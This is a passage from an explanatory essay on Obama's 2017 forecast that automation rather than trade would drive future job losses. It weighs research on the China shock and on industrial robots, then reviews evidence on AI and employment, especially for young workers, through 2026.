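"Middle-class" is also a loose term. A full-time job at just under $20 an hour pays about $41,000 a year, and a couple with two such jobs might well call themselves middle-class. Counting them as middle-class resolves much of the disagreement, but it leaves out the many workers who earned far less and whose jobs the officials thought were most at risk.

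### "Overseas"

The larger difference is in how certain Obama and the officials were. Obama said flatly that the next dislocations would come from automation rather than from overseas. The officials thought AI might have no large new effects, or might cause a much bigger shock than earlier technologies had. They wrote that it was "not possible to make specific predictions", though they expected drivers and cashiers to face disruption. They also warned that the effects of automation might be hard to separate from those of globalisation, weaker competition, workers' reduced bargaining power and past policy.

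The December report's evidence on the harm that automation could do came partly from research on trade. The report cited a study of American communities exposed to Chinese imports to show that a shock to a local economy can depress wages and employment for years. It assumed that a town that loses its main employer to a machine would suffer in a similar way.

The officials saw this uncertainty about causes as a reason to help workers across the whole economy. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme, offered retraining and income support to people who had lost their jobs because of foreign competition, but someone whose job had gone to a machine did not qualify on that ground. The programme was therefore designed for the wrong cause if, as Obama predicted, automation drove the next wave of job losses. Its eligibility rule was also hard to apply if, as his officials argued, the cause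 of a job loss was often unclear. The officials suggested exploring whether to extend the programme to workers displaced by automation. Congress did not extend it, and later let its authorisation lapse. Since July 2022 the Department of Labor has been unable to approve new groups of workers, even those who lose their jobs to imports.

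## Whether automation or trade drove the job losses that followed

Obama's sentence about automation in his farewell address was a forecast with no date or measure. Nine days later, he discussed jobs that were already disappearing in his last official interview as president, with the podcast Pod Save America. He said the data showed that "the jobs that are going away are primarily going away because of automation", according to FreightWaves' *Automation is relentless*. He expected this to accelerate, citing driverless Uber cars and similar losses in office buildings.

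Many of the people who argued about Obama's view in 2016 and 2017 treated claims about the causes of past and future job losses as one claim. The two need different evidence, because machines could cause the next losses even if imports destroyed most of the factory jobs lost before 2017.

### What happened to the factory jobs

*The long term jobs killer is not China* (2016), a New York Times article from the month before the farewell address, argued that automation, more than trade, drove the job losses. Its main example was the steel industry, which lost 400,000 people, three-quarters of its workforce, between 1962 and 2005 but shipped as much steel as before. The economists Allan Collard-Wexler and Jan De Loecker traced the losses to the minimill, a newer kind of steel plant, and the effect remained strong after they allowed for trade and unionisation. Researchers at Ball State University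 attributed about 13 percent of job losses across manufacturing to trade and the rest to higher productivity. A post on the economics site Econlib (2016) argued more bluntly that people who were upset about trade were really upset about automation, since American factories were producing 85 percent more goods with far fewer workers.

Arguments of this kind use output per worker to measure automation, but Susan Houseman, an economist at the Upjohn Institute, showed that this can be misleading. Much of the measured growth in manufacturing productivity came from computers and electronics. Statisticians adjust output for quality, so if a factory makes the same number of computers with faster chips, its measured output rises sharply, even if no machine has replaced a worker. Trade can also raise productivity. A manufacturer that starts buying parts from China instead of making them needs fewer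 workers for each finished product.

The timing of the losses also fits poorly with the automation view. Manufacturing employment stayed between 17.5 and 19.5 million from 1965 to 2000, then fell to just over 11 million by 2011, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Brad DeLong is far too lenient on trade policy’s role*. The institute, a think tank with close ties to trade unions, pointed out that automation had been faster in the stable decades than during the collapse. It argued that something else must have changed, and suggested the trade deficit, which began to grow quickly after the Asian financial crisis of 1997.

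Some critics outside the labour movement also objected to blaming robots alone, including the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that usually champions new technology. The foundation estimated that closing the trade deficit in manufactured goods would create 1.3 million jobs, according to ManufacturingTomorrow (2017).

Some of the disagreement is only about which period to consider. Dean Baker, an economist and one of the most persistent critics of the automation explanation, conceded that over a long enough period automation "certainly swamps the impact of trade", but argued that the growing trade deficit had mattered more over the previous 20 years. The steel example covers 43 years, most of them before China was a large exporter, so it does little to explain why factory employment collapsed after 2000.

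### Comparing places

Comparing places is a better way to separate the causes, and David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson did this for Chinese imports. They divided the country into commuting zones, areas where people live and work, and identified which zones had specialised in the goods that China later exported. A critical essay from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) explains the method. If one zone began with 4 percent of the country's jobs in an industry and another with 2 percent, the economists assumed that rising Chinese imports in that industry affected the first zone twice as much. They added up these effects across industries to measure each zone's exposure. Because American demand can also raise imports, they used China's exports to other rich countries to isolate the part of the increase caused by changes in China.

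Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, followed 722 US commuting zones from 2000 to 2019. They estimated that import competition reduced the share of people with manufacturing jobs by 1.54 percentage points, or 55 percent of the observed decline. The shock had levelled off by 2010, but employment and income in the most exposed places were still depressed in 2019. They also found that average real incomes appeared to have fallen in a substantial fraction of zones, even with generous allowance for cheaper goods.

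Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo used a similar design to study industrial robots. They took the spread of robots in 19 industries, identified the commuting zones with most of their workers in those industries, and compared changes in jobs and pay. According to MIT Sloan's summary, the country added about one robot per thousand workers between 1990 and 2007. Relative to a zone with no exposure to robots, the average zone's employment rate fell by 0.39 percentage points and its wages fell by 0.77 percent.

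The national effect was smaller because robots also make goods cheaper for buyers elsewhere. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), the published version, Acemoglu and Restrepo put it at 0.2 percentage points for each additional robot per thousand workers. Robohub gives this as about 3.3 workers replaced per robot nationally, compared with six in the robot's own area.

In a working-age population of roughly 200 million, 0.2 percentage points is about 400,000 jobs. Factory employment fell by more than 6 million between 1997 and 2011. The periods do not match exactly, but robots cannot account for most of the decline. Houseman reached the same conclusion in the Upjohn Institute's *Understanding the Decline in Manufacturing Employment*. She said robots could displace many workers in future, but factories still had too few to explain more than a tiny share of past losses.

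Even that estimate had critics. Comparing places shows how much worse exposed areas did than others, but economists need further assumptions to turn that difference into a national total. Mishel and Bivens (2017), in *The zombie robot argument lurches on*, called Acemoglu and Restrepo's assumptions unrealistic. National claims about the China shock also depend on further assumptions, and the AEI essay argues that the shock's estimated effect on manufacturing jobs was small anyway.

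Industrial robots are only one kind of automation, and Acemoglu and Restrepo found that their effect was distinct from that of other computer equipment. A reply to Baker in the Boston Review argued that technology as a whole was a more powerful force than globalisation. That may be true of wages across the economy over several decades, but the evidence is stronger for trade than for automation as the cause of the factory job losses after 2000. If Obama was referring to those losses on the podcast, his remark was wrong.

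This criticism does not refute his farewell forecast. If the China shock levelled off in 2010, Obama had good reason in 2017 to expect the next shock to have a different cause.

### Doubts about the forecast

Baker answered the address within days on the website of the Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR), making two objections to the forecast. First, if machines were replacing workers quickly, output per hour would be rising quickly, but it had been rising slowly for years, and official forecasters expected that to continue. Second, he rejected the idea that fast automation has to hurt workers. Productivity grew by almost 3 percent a year between 1947 and 1973, when unemployment was generally low and wages rose fast, because strong unions won workers a share of the gains. He blamed the later trouble on policy, including weaker unions and interest rates set to keep people out of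 work.

Slow productivity growth was good evidence about the recent past but weaker evidence about the technology Obama was discussing, which firms had not yet adopted. Baker's point about bargaining power is harder to answer, and Obama partly agreed with it, since his new social compact included the power to unionise.

The new administration was even less worried. Steven Mnuchin, Trump's treasury secretary, said in March 2017 that the loss of human jobs to AI was "50-100 more years" away and "not even on our radar screen", according to Axios' *Mnuchin* (2017). Engadget's *Treasury secretary doesn't see AI as a threat to jobs* (2017) reported that he did not count self-driving cars as AI because they used existing technology. This definition was so narrow that it excluded almost any AI that could threaten jobs, since a technology would no longer count as AI once it worked.

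### From 2017 to 2022

No wave of job losses occurred in the three years after Obama left office. The official unemployment rate fell from 4.7 percent in January 2017 to 3.5 percent in February 2020. The pandemic then eliminated about 22 million jobs in two months. This was by far the largest economic dislocation of the period, and neither automation nor trade caused it. By the end of 2022, unemployment was back to about 3.5 percent, and factories employed roughly half a million more people than when Obama gave his farewell address.

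Trade did eliminate some jobs in these years, though partly because of American policy. Trump put tariffs on imports in 2018 and 2019 to protect domestic producers. Aaron Flaaen and Justin Pierce, economists at the Federal Reserve, found that the tariffs reduced factory employment on balance, because more expensive parts and foreign retaliation eliminated more jobs than protection added. Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Anne Beck found no job gains in the protected industries and job losses from retaliation, mainly in farming. In 2025 Autor and Hanson warned of a second China shock, in advanced industries such as electric cars and batteries, whereas Obama had predicted that the next wave of economic dislocation would come from automation rather than from overseas.

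### Since ChatGPT

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave employers a general-purpose tool for office work. The most detailed American evidence on what followed comes from the payroll records of millions of workers. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no economy-wide loss of jobs associated with AI up to June 2026, but they did find a large gap among people aged 22 to 25. Since November 2022, employment in that age group had fallen by about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10 percent in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15 percent lower a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

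Several details point towards AI. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them, while employment was flat or rising where they use it more as an aid. The gap kept widening well after interest rates had peaked, and it remained when the economists left out technology firms. Young people's employment fell most in work that relies on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which a language model can reproduce. Employment of experienced people rose in work that depends on practice and mentoring.

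Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks once they account for education, some of it began before people used AI tools widely, and national surveys show smaller differences than the payroll data. When they allowed for changes in each firm's overall hiring, the results had the same direction but depended more on how they set up the calculation.

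Other research is less alarming. A business guide from Digital Applied (2026) summarises a March 2026 study by Anthropic, the AI company, which found only a small and statistically insignificant difference in unemployment between workers exposed to AI and those insulated from it. The study also found that workers aged 22 to 25 were 14 percent less likely to find a job in an exposed occupation, a result its researchers called only marginally significant. Hallas (2026) reported in October, in *Big Tech's negative take on AI economic future sparks questions*, that experts thought the job market had turned out far better than forecast, even in industries they considered sensitive to AI.

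The national figures do not look like mass displacement either. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, although payrolls shrank by 6,000 that month, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with more than 1.5 million total U.S. layoffs in an ordinary month. The count depends on companies' own explanations, and some may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, while others may not disclose AI's role.

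A count of layoffs would also miss most of the change in the payroll data, because firms mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. A 23-year-old graduate still looking for a first job has not been displaced in the usual sense, because they had no job to lose. Most of the help in the December report was for people who had lost a job, and measures such as wage insurance would do nothing for that graduate.

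### Who is exposed

Obama's officials expected AI to put the most pressure on low-paid work. With language models, higher-paid workers are generally more exposed. Digital Applied reports that the most exposed workers earn about 47 percent more than unexposed workers. The officials ranked jobs on the assumption that machines would struggle with originality and persuasion. Language models can now write a competent memo or sales pitch, while much low-paid work, such as cleaning and caring for people, still has to be done by hand.

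Exposure measures how much of a job AI could do or speed up, so a well-paid worker in an exposed job may get more done rather than be harmed. So far the people losing ground are the youngest in these occupations, who tend to be the worst paid in them. Not all the exposed jobs are good ones. In a policy brief, SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, gives customer service representatives as one of two examples of an occupation where older workers have held steady while young ones have not. The officials were wrong about which occupations would be most exposed, but low earners have still been hurt.

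### The drivers

The December report's most concrete prediction was about job losses in driving, but those losses had not appeared in the employment figures by the mid-2020s. The number of heavy-truck drivers, the largest group in the CEA's count, rose from 1.68 million in May 2015 to a little over 2 million in May 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

Driverless vehicles arrived later and more unevenly than people expected in 2016. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix that year, and by 2025 it also operated in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Customers in the last two cities could order its cars through Uber's app, so Obama's "driverless Uber" did eventually exist. Trucks are further behind. Aurora, a Pittsburgh company, began hauling freight between Dallas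 and Houston without a driver in May 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the cab at the truck maker's request.

The CEA set no date, so none of this refutes it. But the workers Obama worried about most in Pittsburgh were not the first to feel the effects of AI. A self-driving truck has to be safe on public roads before it can replace a driver, while a law firm can try out a language model in an afternoon and have a person check the result.

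### What Obama has said since

Obama has kept his forecast but changed his mind about whom it applies to. At first he mostly repeated the political argument of the farewell address. In May 2017 he told a conference in Milan that rising inequality would bring a "backlash and resistance to technology and change and globalization" (Kowitt, 2017).

By November 2023 Obama had begun to doubt retraining as a remedy, though it had been central to his officials' plan and to their case against a basic income. Slashdot's *Former President Obama Warns 'Disruptive' AI May Require Rethinking Jobs* quotes an interview with The Verge in which he admitted to some "naivete" during his presidency about retraining people as coders. He now thought the country might have to reconsider the length of the working week and the link between health insurance and employment.

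He gave a fuller account at Hamilton College in April 2025. According to Rev's transcript, *Obama Speaks at Hamilton College*, he said AI was to some degree "an extension of this long trend towards automation", but could now do high-level intellectual work. He estimated that the most advanced models already coded better than 60 or 70 percent of coders, and he expected much of that well-paid work to disappear. He also predicted that law firms and accountants would face as much disruption as steel mills and textile factories had. In 2017 he had offered education as part of the answer, but he now said that an education in coding might not protect people and that all but the very best coders would be better off with a liberal arts degree.

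Obama returned to trade at Hamilton, saying that globalisation had increased inequality and that the country "did not take care of" people who lost factory jobs. He called this a failure of American policy, not of globalisation itself. This was closer to Baker's view than Obama's podcast remark had been, because he accepted that people had lost jobs to trade and blamed the government for what happened to them afterwards.

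In September 2026 Obama urged Democrats to campaign on AI and to plan concretely for job losses. "Where is that going to hit? How are we going to respond?" he asked at an event with House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries, according to Fortune's *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026). The same month, at Colgate University, he gave law firms as his example. Stenlund (2026), in *Obama varnar för AI:s jobbslakt*, reports that he argued AI is expensive and that a firm pays for it so it can do without its junior lawyers.

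Hiring figures do not yet support this. Employment among 2025 law graduates was close to a record, and large firms hired more of them than any other kind of employer did, according to Law360's *Law Grad Employment Remains High As BigLaw Drives Hires*. But large firms typically recruit students a year or two before they graduate, so they made many of these offers when AI models were much weaker.

Jason Furman, who chaired Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, has moved in the same direction. In October 2026 he said that if he were running the council again and had to choose between 20 economists and current AI systems, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly choose the AI systems". Many friends and former colleagues objected. Furman (2026) replied in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* that he might be wrong, but that denying the risks would make them harder to deal with. He saw difficult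 problems in "certain pockets of the labor market" and was particularly concerned about young economists, who learn the profession by doing the work that AI can now do.
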